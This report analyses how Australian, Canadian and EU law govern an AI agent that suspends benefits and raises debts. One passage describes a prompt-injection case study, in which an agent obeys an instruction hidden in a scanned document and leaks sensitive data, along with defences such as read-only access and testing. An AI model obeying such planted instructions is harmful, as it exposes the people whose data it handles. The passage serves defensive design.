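A privacy policy describes an agency's general practices and does not cover individual cases. The OAIC acknowledges that the duty includes no obligation to notify people and no right to request information or contest a decision. Western Australia's privacy law goes further. Since 1 July 2026, it has required the bodies it covers to notify people when they use ADM for significant decisions, explain on request how they use it, and let people ask for human intervention.

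The recipient in the benefits example can therefore learn from the policy that software raises debts, but not what it did with her file. Any rights she has to reasons and review come from social security and administrative law. The agency can also leave out commercially confidential information about the system, which could matter if a private company built the agent.

The duty has some enforcement behind it, because parliament listed breaches of principle 1.7 among the contraventions that can lead to civil penalties. OAIC (2026) announced the regulator's first infringement and compliance notices on 3 December. None can concern the ADM duty, which starts a week later.

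The public might learn more through freedom of information law, which already requires agencies to publish operational information. In October 2025 the OAIC checked what 23 agencies with statutory authority for ADM had published. Based on the percentages in the issues paper, four agencies disclosed using ADM, two probably used it without disclosing it, and the OAIC could not tell whether the other 17 used it. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* recommends that agencies publish which statute authorises their ADM, whether they use it, and a list of the decisions involved, with easily understood examples. Such a list would be more useful than a line in a privacy policy to someone trying to work out whether a machine raised a debt against them.

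In the same review, the OAIC could not establish whether 17 of these agencies (74%) used ADM, and some of them may not use it at all. The Law Council misreads this figure when it cites the review as evidence that 74% had not disclosed their use of ADM.

The Law Council generally supported the new principle, but its main criticism is that privacy law is a limited tool for regulating ADM, because the duty concerns disclosure and gives people no substantive rights. It calls the "substantially and directly related" test "high and narrow", and expects many organisations to comply with a generic sentence saying that a computer may help process applications, which would be accurate but almost useless. It also warns that agencies could avoid disclosure by adding a nominal human check to a system that in practice determines the result. It therefore wants the regulator to ask whether anyone actually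 exercises oversight, as well as whether they could.

Practitioners told the Law Council that this already happens with the aged-care assessment tool that Chaney criticised. An algorithm sets each applicant's funding band, and caseworkers have little authority to depart from it, whatever the legislation provides. Over less than three months to January 2026, the health department received 414 formal requests to review the tool's outcomes.

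The Law Council wants a binding framework for government in which a statute must expressly authorise any automated decision-making used to exercise a statutory power. An agency would have to assess whether the system suited that power before using it, and notify people when automation played a significant part in a decision. Anyone affected could request reasons, and the agency would need a full audit trail to support those reasons. The audit trail would be the biggest change for the benefits agent, because it would have to connect the debt at step 7 to the record match at step 3.

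Two OAIC documents suggest that the regulator also considers a privacy policy insufficient. One describes the federal duty as "less onerous" than Western Australia's. In the other, an earlier submission to the Attorney-General's Department titled *AGD consultation paper use of automated decision making by government*, the OAIC argued that a legal framework for ADM needs strong and consistent transparency, accountability and safeguards. Both documents predate the Law Council's July submission.

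### The government's AI policy

The *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* deals with what happens inside an agency. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets digital policy for the federal government, issued an update that took effect on 15 December 2025. The new requirements start in stages, in June and December 2026. The policy covers most federal agencies, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. It applies only to AI, so unlike the new privacy duty, it would not have covered Robodebt.

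Each agency must name accountable officials to oversee how it carries out the policy. Each use of AI above a certain level of importance also needs its own owner, an entry in an internal register and an impact assessment. The DTA's assessment tool consists of questions based on Australia's AI ethics principles, which include fairness, privacy and the ability to contest an outcome. Officials use it to rate how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. A system that suspends payments and raises debts would very likely get a high rating.

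Agencies report high-risk uses to the DTA, and an AI Review Committee drawn from across government can examine them and offer advice. The agency still decides whether to go ahead. Advice from outside the department is harder to ignore, but leaving the decision with the agency is a weak point, given that Robodebt went ahead despite internal legal advice.

The assessment concerns a use of AI and need not be tied to a single decision, so one assessment can cover all eight steps if the agency describes the use broadly enough. Reviewers should therefore check the description before the ratings.

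The public sees little of this. Agencies must publish a plain-language statement about their use of AI that indicates whether AI may significantly affect people without human review, but the OAIC notes that these statements are meant to give only a high-level overview. Until October 2026, the OAIC said in its own statement that it did not use AI for any of its functions. According to APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, a web page that tracks changes to the statement with help from an AI model, the new version discloses several uses, including summarising material in regulatory cases. The new version, which went online with "XXXXX" in place of the date of its last update, also names a Chief AI Officer and an accountable officer, mentions an internal register, and commits the office to not using AI for statutory or administrative decisions.

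### The agentic AI addendum

In June 2026 the DTA issued its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. Under three of its criteria, agencies "must" assign human accountability for decisions that result from agents, maintain human oversight, and explain how the system reaches decisions, for instance by keeping the model's written reasoning. Under two others, they "should" set up an orchestration layer and manage the agent's memory.

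Under the accountability criterion, the DTA suggests making a person accountable for an agent's behaviour, decisions and outcomes "even where decisions are made autonomously across multiple steps", and keeping records that allow an auditor to trace that accountability back to the agent's actions. It also suggests defining who is accountable for data that passes to or from outside systems. In the benefits example, a named official would answer for the whole run, including the tax records that arrive at step 2 and the file that goes to the collector at step 8. That would make it difficult for each office to blame the one before it. However, making an official accountable does not give them legal power to decide, and the addendum cannot confer that power.

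Agencies can choose between two oversight models. With a human in the loop, a person must approve a step or decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system run and can intervene but does not approve each step. The benefits agency's existing model is therefore permitted. The DTA adds more demanding measures, including real-time monitoring, human review at key stages, and processes that let people intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

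Staff may be able to reverse every action the agent takes in the payment system, but some actions could still cause irreversible harm. Staff can lift a suspension and pay the arrears, cancel a debt, and recall a file from the collector, but a recipient who has missed her rent may lose her home before the arrears arrive. An agency that looked only at its own records could conclude that no action needed special treatment, although the debt and the suspension should still qualify as high-risk. Even then, a process that enables intervention is weaker than a rule that a person must approve the action first.

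The word "must" also does not clearly apply to the detailed measures listed under each criterion. Under accountability and explanation, the measures follow the words "This may include", which makes them examples. The list under oversight has no introductory words, so it is unclear whether intervention in irreversible actions is compulsory or another example. An agency could meet the literal wording of the three criteria with a named official, a monitoring screen and a general account of how the agent works.

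Some of the more useful controls are among the recommendations, including an orchestration layer. This is software that assigns tasks to agents, manages their access to tools, and determines whether tasks run in sequence, in parallel or only under certain conditions. Such a condition could stop step 8 from running while a recipient disputes the debt. This would build one of the Royal Commission's recommendations into the software, and would work better than an instruction in the agent's prompt, which the agent might not follow correctly, or at all.

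An agent with memory can carry an error from one task to the next. The DTA distinguishes the temporary state an agent holds during a task, short-term memory that lasts for a session, and long-term memory that persists across sessions. If the benefits agent stores an old address in long-term memory, it may keep sending letters there after the recipient has given the agency a new one. The addendum recommends rules for resolving contradictions, removing outdated information and protecting memory against tampering, as well as limits on how long agencies keep an agent's memory. Agencies need to set those limits carefully, because the old address may be the only evidence of why the recipient never replied.

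The text does not make clear whether the addendum binds agencies. The DTA describes it as "best practice guidance", but also says that agencies using agents "are expected to apply" it together with the main technical standard. "Must" probably marks what an agency has to do to meet the standard, while meeting the standard is itself an expectation within government. No statute requires agencies to comply. An agency head can order staff to comply, and an auditor or the Ombudsman can criticise an agency that does not, but a recipient could not have a debt set aside merely because the agency had ignored the addendum. To show what went wrong in her case, she might need a record of the agent's prompts, inputs and outputs. The addendum covers that record under memory management, where it uses "should" rather than "must".

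## How does Canada's directive treat a chain of automated steps?

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that makes or supports a decision about a person at any point in the process. It therefore applies to most of the benefits agent's steps, regardless of which one counts as "the" decision. Its safeguards fit a chain of steps less well because they depend on one risk score for the whole system, and the strictest safeguard requires a person to make the "final decision".

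### A rule inside government

The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees federal spending and administration, issued the Directive under the Financial Administration Act. It took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff report by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies from before the 2023 amendments, explains that departments must follow a directive. The consequences of ignoring one range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on a department's authority. When the report was written, the Treasury Board's Secretariat had not disciplined anyone over this Directive. A department can apply to a government review board for an exception if it explains why it cannot comply.

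These sanctions do not directly help the person a decision affects. Mabkhout argues in *Directive* that such instruments, including Canada's Directive, lack a truly binding legal status. A recipient probably could not get a debt cancelled just because the department skipped its risk assessment, but she could cite the omission in court. In *Baker v Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada treated an officer's departure from ministerial guidelines as a sign that the decision was unreasonable.

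The Directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency and the Invest in Canada Hub are excluded because of their founding statutes. The Directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces. National security systems are exempt, but the government asks departments to follow as much of the Directive as secrecy allows. Provinces, which pay most social assistance in Canada, make their own rules. Ontario passed a law on public-sector AI in 2024, but its AI provisions still await regulations, and Manitoba followed with a statute in June 2026, according to Etemad (2026) in *SCITUS*.

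The Revenue Agency's exemption matters most for benefits. The agency pays the Canada child benefit as well as collecting tax, so if it ran the benefits agent, the Directive would not apply to any of the eight steps. If the department responsible for Employment Insurance ran the agent, the Directive would apply to the department's use of tax records at step 2, but not to the Revenue Agency systems that produced them.

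### What departments must do

The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, after a fourth review. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply, according to Etemad. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows the proposed wording beside the 2023 version. Current guidance numbers some duties differently, so the final version must differ from the proposal in places, but most cross-references still match.

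Under the 2024 text, a department must do most of the work before launch. It must consult its lawyers at the concept stage, test the data and the model for accuracy and bias, and complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. For all but the lowest-risk systems, it must also have an outside expert review the system and publish at least a summary of the findings. It must then send the Secretariat a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent. After launch, it must tell people that software makes or assists the decision, explain the result, monitor outcomes, and tell people about "timely, effective, and easy to access" ways to challenge a decision.

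The amendments also require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides of the system, and to use those records to find and fix faults. Robodebt had no such process, so the averaging continued after a tribunal ruled against it. A tribunal ruling may not count as a complaint or an override, but the directive also requires departments to monitor whether the system complies with the legislation, and a ruling that it does not would be hard to leave out of that monitoring.

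A department must also validate that the data it feeds into a system is relevant, accurate and up to date. This duty applies to step 4, the income estimate, where an accurate yearly tax total could still be irrelevant to a fortnightly benefit.

The duty to explain is less certain to help. Except at the lowest risk level, people are entitled to a detailed explanation of any decision that denies them a benefit or service or "involves a regulatory action". A debt for past overpayment is not clearly either, although it rests on a finding that the person was not entitled to the money. The explanation covers the principal factors behind the output and how officers used it. The recipient would learn that the debt came from her tax record, but perhaps not that the agent had chosen between two records under similar names.

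### How the scope reaches a chain

The Directive defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Directive applies when a department uses such a system to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses the 2023 version and suggests that its definition may extend to an agent that delegates or transacts. The proposed amendments kept the wording that this view depends on.

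Canada's directive applies even if a system automates only part of the process and an officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's scope guide includes systems that give an officer information, make an assessment that influences the officer, or make "one or more decisions in a series of decisions" leading to the final one. The Canadian scope has no threshold like the one in Australia's new privacy duty, which covers a contributing program only if its contribution is "substantially and directly related" to the decision.

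There are exclusions, though. A system is outside the Directive if it only performs clerical tasks, automates calculations, or applies straightforward criteria set by law, such as a minimum age of 18. Taken one at a time, the eight steps sort roughly as follows:

| Step | In scope on its own? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notices a mismatch | Probably | It picks out a person for scrutiny, and launching an investigation into someone's conduct is a listed administrative decision |
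| 2. Fetches tax records | Probably not | Retrieval is clerical, unless the agent chooses which records to use |
| 3. Matches the records | Yes | Data matching and fuzzy matching are listed examples |
| 4. Estimates income | Yes, if the department devised the method | A plain calculation is outside, but choosing how to spread income over a year takes judgement |
| 5. Writes to the recipient | Arguable | Sending a standard letter is clerical, while choosing the questions and the deadline is not |
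| 6. Suspends payment | Yes, unless the law leaves no choice | It affects the recipient's interests |
| 7. Raises a debt | Yes, unless the law leaves no choice | It creates a liability |
| 8. Refers the debt | Arguable | Referring every unpaid debt is clerical, while selecting debts is not |

Canada's Directive is more likely to cover step 3, the matching of records, than Australia's rules are, because an Australian agency could call that step clerical. The Directive's coverage of steps 6 and 7 is less certain than it appears. If regulations said that payment stops after 30 days without a reply, software that applied the rule would not replace anyone's judgement, so a department could treat the suspension as outside the Directive, however much it hurt the recipient.

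### Could an agent made of clerical steps escape?

A department might say that the software retrieves files, performs a calculation, sends standard letters and applies the statute, and that no part of this chain replaces judgement. For a fixed program, that argument could succeed if every rule came from legislation. But officials chose Robodebt's income-averaging formula themselves rather than taking it from legislation, and the scope guide includes systems that rely on criteria people developed with their own judgement.

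But the officials who ran Robodebt treated averaging as an acceptable way to apply the law. A department with the same belief could classify its formula as a calculation and never get the legal consultation or expert review that might have corrected the error. The exclusion therefore depends on the department reading its own statute correctly. A cautious department would treat a system as covered whenever lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the formula follows the law.

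The argument that the Directive does not apply is weaker for an AI agent, because the agent chooses which clerical tasks to do and in what order. An officer who made those choices would be exercising judgement, so software that makes them replaces an officer's judgement. A department could remove the choices by fixing the order of the steps. That would make the system more predictable, but it would also strengthen the argument that the system falls outside the Directive.

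Splitting the agent into several systems would do less to avoid the rules in Canada than it might in Australia, because Canada's directive covers a system that makes one decision in a series. The record matcher would need its own assessment. A separate tool that only fetched files or posted letters might not need one, and then nobody would have to assess how an error passes from one tool to the next.

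The Directive excludes research and sandbox trials, but it covers a pilot or beta test if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. A department could stay within the exclusion by running the agent on copies of real files and discarding the results. The exclusion would no longer apply if the agent used the live mail system to send even one recipient a deadline.

### Scoring the risk

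The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that places a system in one of four levels, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. Level I covers scores up to 25% of the risk points, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75% and level IV up to 100%. Officials complete the assessment at the start of design and again before launch.

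A department that earns at least 60 of the 75 mitigation points (80%) deducts 15% from its raw risk score. Suppose the benefits agent scores 98 of the 169 risk points, or 58%, which puts it in level III. Earning 60 mitigation points would lower its score to 83.3, or 49.3%, and move it to level II, while earning 59 would leave it in level III.

That move changes who can make the final decision and who can approve the system. At level III, under the 2024 text, a person must make the final decision, and people must have a clearly defined role in the process and review the system's outputs for accuracy. The deputy head, the department's top official, must approve the system. At level II, the system can decide without direct human involvement as long as staff check its quality and can override it. An assistant deputy minister can approve a level II system. Staff watch the benefits agent but do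 not approve its decisions, so it could run at level II but not at level III.

The same discount can move any system with a raw score between 51% and just under 59% from level III to level II. It can also move a system with a raw score as high as 88% from level IV to level III, so that it no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval.

There is a reasonable case for the discount, because it rewards departments that design their systems well. But it treats good procedures as a substitute for a human decision, and the two prevent different harms. An audit trail helps the recipient show later what went wrong, but it does not stop the agent from suspending her payment.

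Officials must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question, an instruction that is harder to defend. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can make a system look safer than it is. A system with 88 risk points (52%) would drop from level III to level II if the department could not answer questions worth four of those points. Officials are likely to have more unanswered questions about agents than about fixed rules, whose behaviour is known in advance.

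The questionnaire also gives little weight to the features that distinguish agents. Data is worth up to 55 points and impact up to 52, while the sections on the system and its algorithm are together worth up to 32, or 19% of the total. The section on the decision has one question, worth up to eight points, and asks for a description of the administrative decision the system makes or supports.

The benefits agent makes at least two such decisions, because it suspends a payment and raises a debt. If the department identifies only the debt as a decision, the level III rule requires a person at step 7, but the agent can still suspend the payment at step 6 on its own. The requirement for human involvement during the process might cover the suspension, but the department defines where that involvement occurs. The better reading is that a suspension affects the recipient's interests and so is an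 administrative decision with its own final moment. On that reading, the department would need a person at both steps.

### When an agent gains a tool or a new model

A department must update its assessment when a system's functions or scope change. Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, significant modifications include better analytical capabilities, a different group of clients, and use for another service. They do not include maintenance, security patches, a straightforward change of hosting, or retraining that does not significantly affect what the model can do.

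Linking the benefits agent to the debt collector's system clearly changes what the agent does, so it should lead to a new assessment. Adding a tool that looks up addresses seems closer to maintenance, but it determines whether the letter at step 5 reaches the recipient.

Replacing the agent's language model with a more capable one should count as an upgrade. Two other cases are less clear because the guide's lists do not mention them: a supplier changing a hosted model without changing its name, and staff rewriting the agent's instructions. The guide's general test is whether a change could affect the decision, and a new instruction to suspend after 14 days instead of 28 would clearly meet it.

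The 2024 text also requires departments to obtain and keep every released version of the software components they use. This is straightforward for a program on a department's own servers, but a department that uses a supplier's model over the internet may never hold a copy. It may then be unable to rerun a disputed case on the version used to decide it.

### The 2026 guide on agents

The Government of Canada's guide on agentic AI gives more practical advice about all this. It sets out four levels of autonomy, using the example of scheduling a meeting:

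1. **Assistive:** the software suggests times, and a person sends the invitations.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** it drafts an invitation for a person to approve.
3. **High autonomy:** it schedules the meeting from a general instruction, logs what it did and notifies the user.
4. **Adaptive autonomy:** it watches for changes, reschedules within set limits and passes exceptions to a person.

The benefits agent is closest to adaptive autonomy, because it monitors payroll data and opens files without a request. These autonomy levels are separate from the four impact levels, so an adaptive agent that books meetings may need no impact assessment, while an assistive tool that recommends refusing benefits could reach impact level III.

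The guide adds two principles for agents. One is bounded autonomy, which means restricting an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope before it starts. The agent should have read-only access by default and gain the power to act only for the step that needs it. The benefits agent would read records at steps 2 to 4 and draft a letter at step 5, with no standing power to suspend payments. The guide also recommends limiting how often an agent can act. A cap of 50 suspensions a day would stop a bad match from affecting thousands of people before anyone noticed, although the suspensions under the cap could still be wrong.

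Recoverability means that staff can pause or stop an agent and return its systems to a safe state. The agent's actions go into a log that it cannot alter, and the off switch is outside the agent. Where staff cannot fully undo an action, they should preview and approve it first, and lawyers should identify uses for which an agent would be inappropriate. Besides restoring a database, a department may need legal power to reverse a decision it has already made.

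The guide's most demanding advice is that designers should include a human check on each action that changes a system's state, such as sending, approving, spending or updating a record. An action is exempt only if its expected impact is "demonstrably low" and staff can trivially reverse it. Steps 5 to 8 would all need a check, and so would step 3 if the agent saved the match to the recipient's file. This goes well beyond the Directive at level II, which lets the whole chain run without approval. The checks would also create a lot of work, and the guide advises departments to plan for fatigue among the people doing them.

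One of the guide's two case studies shows why limits on tools matter even when the instructions are sound. A monitoring agent scans documents, follows an instruction hidden in one of them and exposes sensitive information. In the better version, employees test the agent with misleading prompts before launch. They strip links and scripts from its inputs, give it read-only access and allow it only a few actions, such as adding a tag or sending a file for review. When the agent behaves oddly, they pause it before it shares anything. The benefits agent would face the same danger at step 5, because a recipient's reply or an employer's payslip comes from outside and could contain hidden instructions to close the file or look up somebody else's. The case study is an illustration and doesn't show how often such defences work.

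The guide also recommends reassessing an agent when its tools, data sources, permissions, scope or legal framework change. Reassessment after a legal change would have been useful in Australia, where nobody updated the payment-cancellation software after the 2022 amendment. The list doesn't include a change of model, so a department has to combine this advice with the scope guide to cover that too.

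The guide's advice does not bind departments as the Directive does, even where it uses the word "must". The guide tells officials to find out whether the Directive applies to their agent. If it does, the impact assessment and the requirements for the agent's level are mandatory. A department could ignore the advice on checkpoints at level II without breaking any rule. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* (2026), a web page updated in October, still lists work with agents under generative AI, separately from automated decision-making, so an official who started there could easily think of an agent as a writing tool with extra features.

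### What the public record shows

Early compliance was low. Bitar and colleagues counted five published impact assessments since the Directive took effect in April 2019, though they expected the number to rise. They offered some innocent explanations: older systems were exempt, the pandemic had diverted staff, and some institutions may not have known about the Directive. The 2024 text made the Secretariat responsible for monitoring how departments carry out the Directive and publishing a yearly summary of their reports, which should make missing assessments easier to spot.

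In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems across federal bodies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. It found that 86% of the systems were for internal use and 44% were still in development. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Few explained how staff learn to interpret the outputs or how far they can disagree with them. The paper concludes that the register presents AI as a reliable tool and offers "visibility without contestability".

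Employees use "internal" systems, but the results can still affect the public. The border agency's search tool, which flags travellers and goods as high-risk, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. A system for Employment Insurance identifies cases where recalculating a claim would change nothing, which presumably helps staff decide which claims not to recalculate. The Directive can apply to both systems.

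The study examined the register rather than the systems, so staff may have received training even where an entry doesn't mention it. Some of the missing detail may be in the impact assessments. But the register fields that Das and colleagues list don't include an impact level or a link to an assessment, so it is hard to tell whether a system needed an assessment and whether the department completed it. The register also covers only AI, so a fixed-rule program like Robodebt's could be subject to the Directive without being listed. The benefits agent would be listed, probably as a single entry about faster processing of overpayments, with no mention that it can stop someone's income at step 6.

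## When is an agent's action a decision under GDPR Article 22?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions about people. It clearly applies when the benefits agent suspends a payment or raises a debt. Whether it also applies to the agent's other steps depends largely on how far courts extend a 2023 judgment about credit scores.

The GDPR binds public bodies as well as companies, and people can enforce it. A recipient who thinks the agency has broken Article 22 can complain to her national data protection authority, which can order the agency to stop. She can also go to court and claim compensation. Canada's directive and Australia's AI policy give her neither option.

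### The three conditions

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, part of the explanatory text at the front of the regulation, states that a decision "may include a measure", and the Court read the word broadly. A suspension can therefore count as a decision even before the agency has settled whether the recipient was overpaid.

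On the second condition, the EU's data protection authorities agreed guidelines in 2017 under which a token human gesture does not count as involvement. To count, a person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider the relevant data. An employee who watches the benefits agent on a dashboard but never opens a particular file has taken no part in the decision on that file, so the employee's power to intervene does not take the suspension outside Article 22. The system need not use AI. The guidelines give the example of speeding fines based purely on camera evidence, and Robodebt's formula would also have qualified.

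The same guidelines mention the refusal of child or housing benefit as a legal effect, so the suspension at step 6 and the debt at step 7 should both meet the third condition. Effects that leave someone's legal position unchanged are harder to judge. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, repeats the guidelines' test. The decision must have the potential to significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, affect them for a long time or permanently, or, at the extreme, exclude or discriminate against them.

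Article 22 is worded as a right, but the CJEU treats it as a ban in principle that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An agency therefore cannot comply by running the agent on everyone and exempting only the people who object.

### When a law authorises the decision

The ban has three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and sets out suitable safeguards. The contract exception rarely helps a benefits agency, because entitlement comes from statute. Consent is also doubtful, because someone who needs the money to pay rent cannot easily refuse. That leaves authorisation by law, and recital 71 mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as one purpose such a law might serve.

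Article 22 lists three minimum safeguards, but only for decisions under the contract and consent exceptions: the person can get a human to intervene, express their point of view, and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must supply the safeguards. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU read recital 71 to require that such a law include at least the same three, along with sound statistical methods and measures to correct inaccuracies and reduce errors.

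The authorising law must also respect the GDPR's general principles, including accuracy and the rule that bodies collect data for specified purposes. If a parliament in the EU passed a law approving Robodebt's income averaging, that alone would not be enough to rely on the exception, because someone could still argue that averaging produces inaccurate data.

French law shows how demanding these conditions can be. Public bodies in France may make individual decisions solely by algorithm if they say so in the decision, use no sensitive data, and understand the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it worked in the person's case. They may not decide internal appeals this way. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld these rules, but barred public bodies from relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the body's control and validation. An agent with a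 fixed model and fixed instructions might pass that test, but one that stores lessons from old files in its long-term memory and applies them to new files comes much closer to revising its own rules.

A further limit applies throughout the EU to sensitive data such as health, ethnicity and trade union membership. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, again with safeguards. Tax totals don't appear to be sensitive, but the recipient might answer the letter at step 5 by explaining that she was in hospital. If the agent takes her reply into account, its decision rests partly on health data. A simpler program that only checked whether a reply had arrived wouldn't use health data, but it would ignore her explanation, which would be worse for her.

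A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, applies when police forces and other bodies with such powers handle personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. It also bans solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect someone, unless a law allows them and provides at least a right to human intervention. The directive has no exceptions for contracts or consent, and it forbids profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data. Recovering an overpayment is not normally a criminal matter, so the GDPR would usually apply to the benefits agent. If the agent passed a file to investigators who can prosecute fraud, their use of the file could fall under the directive, which lets them withhold information to protect an investigation.

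### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said its customers made the lending decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

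The CJEU held that producing an automated credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The score therefore played a determining role and significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant, even though SCHUFA, the agency that produced it, had not itself refused her a loan.

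Much of the Court's reasoning concerns what would happen if the score counted only as preparation and the bank alone made the decision. SCHUFA would then fall outside Article 22 and would not have to give OQ the information that the GDPR requires about the logic of an automated decision. The bank might owe her that information but generally would not have it. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies could get around the rule by dividing the work between them.

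SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions. The obvious candidate was a German statute on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about relying on it because the statute regulated the use of scores, not their creation. A benefits agency could face the same problem. A law that lets a computer raise debts may not let it suspend payments, and if the income estimate were also a decision, it would need its own legal authority.

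According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, two parts of the case were uncontroversial: Article 22 covers refusing credit, and SCHUFA produces its scores automatically. It was less clear that a score could be a decision, and here the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how banks behave. The legal status of a score can therefore depend on how someone else uses it. The same score might be a decision when one bank follows it automatically, but only information when another bank weighs it against an interview. A company that sells scores to both banks may not know whether a particular score counts as a decision.

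### From a credit score to an agent's steps

*SCHUFA* applies most easily when separate bodies carry out different steps. Suppose the tax office matched the records, estimated each person's fortnightly income and sent the benefits agency a list of probable overpayments. If the agency suspended almost everyone on the list, the tax office would be in much the same position as SCHUFA. It would need legal authority for the automated flag and would have to explain the flag to the recipient. In the example as it stands, the tax office only supplies records at step 2 and evaluates nobody, so the judgment probably does not apply to it.

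The case for extending *SCHUFA* to step 4, the income estimate, is weaker when one agency carries out every step. The CJEU described the gap in protection as a risk where three parties are involved, and here there are two. The agency has both the tax records and the estimate, so it cannot tell the recipient that somebody else holds the explanation. Nobody approves the debt, so step 7 is itself a solely automated decision. The recipient's rights apply to that step, and a proper explanation of the logic behind the debt would have to include the estimate. Treating the estimate as a second decision would add little beyond the need for separate legal authority.

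If the agency instead has an officer sign off each debt, it could say that the officer makes the decision and the agent only prepares it. That would leave the same kind of gap in legal protection as in *SCHUFA*. An officer who sees a table of estimated income, a total and an "approve" button may rely on the agent as heavily as the bank relied on the score.

One answer is that the word "solely" already covers this. If the officer approves the debt as a formality, it is an automated decision anyway, and if she really examines the evidence, the estimate need not be treated as a decision. On this view, *SCHUFA* matters only where one body calculates and another decides.

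Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took the broader view two weeks after *SCHUFA*, in a case about a single public body. The public employment service used software to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, and its counsellors made the final decision on what support to offer. The court held that the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what the counsellors did. This seems the better reading, because the CJEU defined "decision" by an act's effect on the person. Someone who loses money because of a bad estimate is affected in the same way whether the officer who relied on it works for the body that produced it or for another one.

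The agency would have to show how officers reach their decisions, which is difficult to prove and which an approval rate alone cannot establish. If officers approve 980 of every 1,000 debts that the agent proposes, they may be deferring to it, or its estimates may be good.

If the income estimate at step 4 can be a decision, a court would probably still not treat the match at step 3 as one, even though a wrong match also determines everything that follows. Recital 71 is concerned with evaluating "personal aspects" of someone, such as their economic situation or reliability. A match only establishes whose record it is, so it doesn't evaluate the person as an income estimate does. A court would probably deal with a wrong match under the GDPR's accuracy principle, which applies to all personal data whether or not there has been a decision.

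The letter at step 5 may have its own legal effect, because benefits law often requires recipients to supply information when the agency formally asks for it. If the letter only invites an explanation, the stronger argument is that the letter and the suspension are one decision, made by setting a deadline and then acting on it. Treating them as one decision would also help the recipient more, because the safeguards would have to cover whether the letter reached her.

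The referral in step 8 probably has a similarly significant effect if the agent picks which debts to send, because a collector's demands can affect someone's finances and behaviour for months. The agency would argue that step 8 only enforces the decision made in step 7. That argument would be stronger if the agency referred every unpaid debt after 60 days.

### Who is responsible for what the agent does?

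The AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing data, like any other computer system. The "controller", the organisation that determines the purposes and means of the processing, remains responsible for complying with the GDPR. The agent's degree of autonomy is a design choice that the controller must document and justify with evidence. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, a law firm's summary, describes this as a distinction between execution and responsibility. The agent may carry out the operations, but they remain legally attributable to the organisation that deployed it.

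When an agent uses outside services, it is harder to tell who else has duties. The AEPD asks what the relationship would be if staff did the same work by hand. If the benefits agent sends a recipient's file to a language model hosted by a supplier, the supplier is a "processor", acting on the agency's behalf. If the agent fetches records from another public body, the two bodies are normally both controllers, each responsible for its own part of the exchange. The agency has to map these data flows and identify everyone's role. The AEPD also lists shifting all responsibility to users or human supervisors as a separate threat.

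Using an agent does not by itself trigger Article 22. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that searches the internet for events and sends employees summaries based on their declared interests. This has no significant effect on anyone, so it is not a decision in the Article 22 sense. Other actions are risky without being decisions. An agent with access to email could send personal information to the wrong person, and the AEPD expects the controller to manage this risk, for example by making certain actions reversible.

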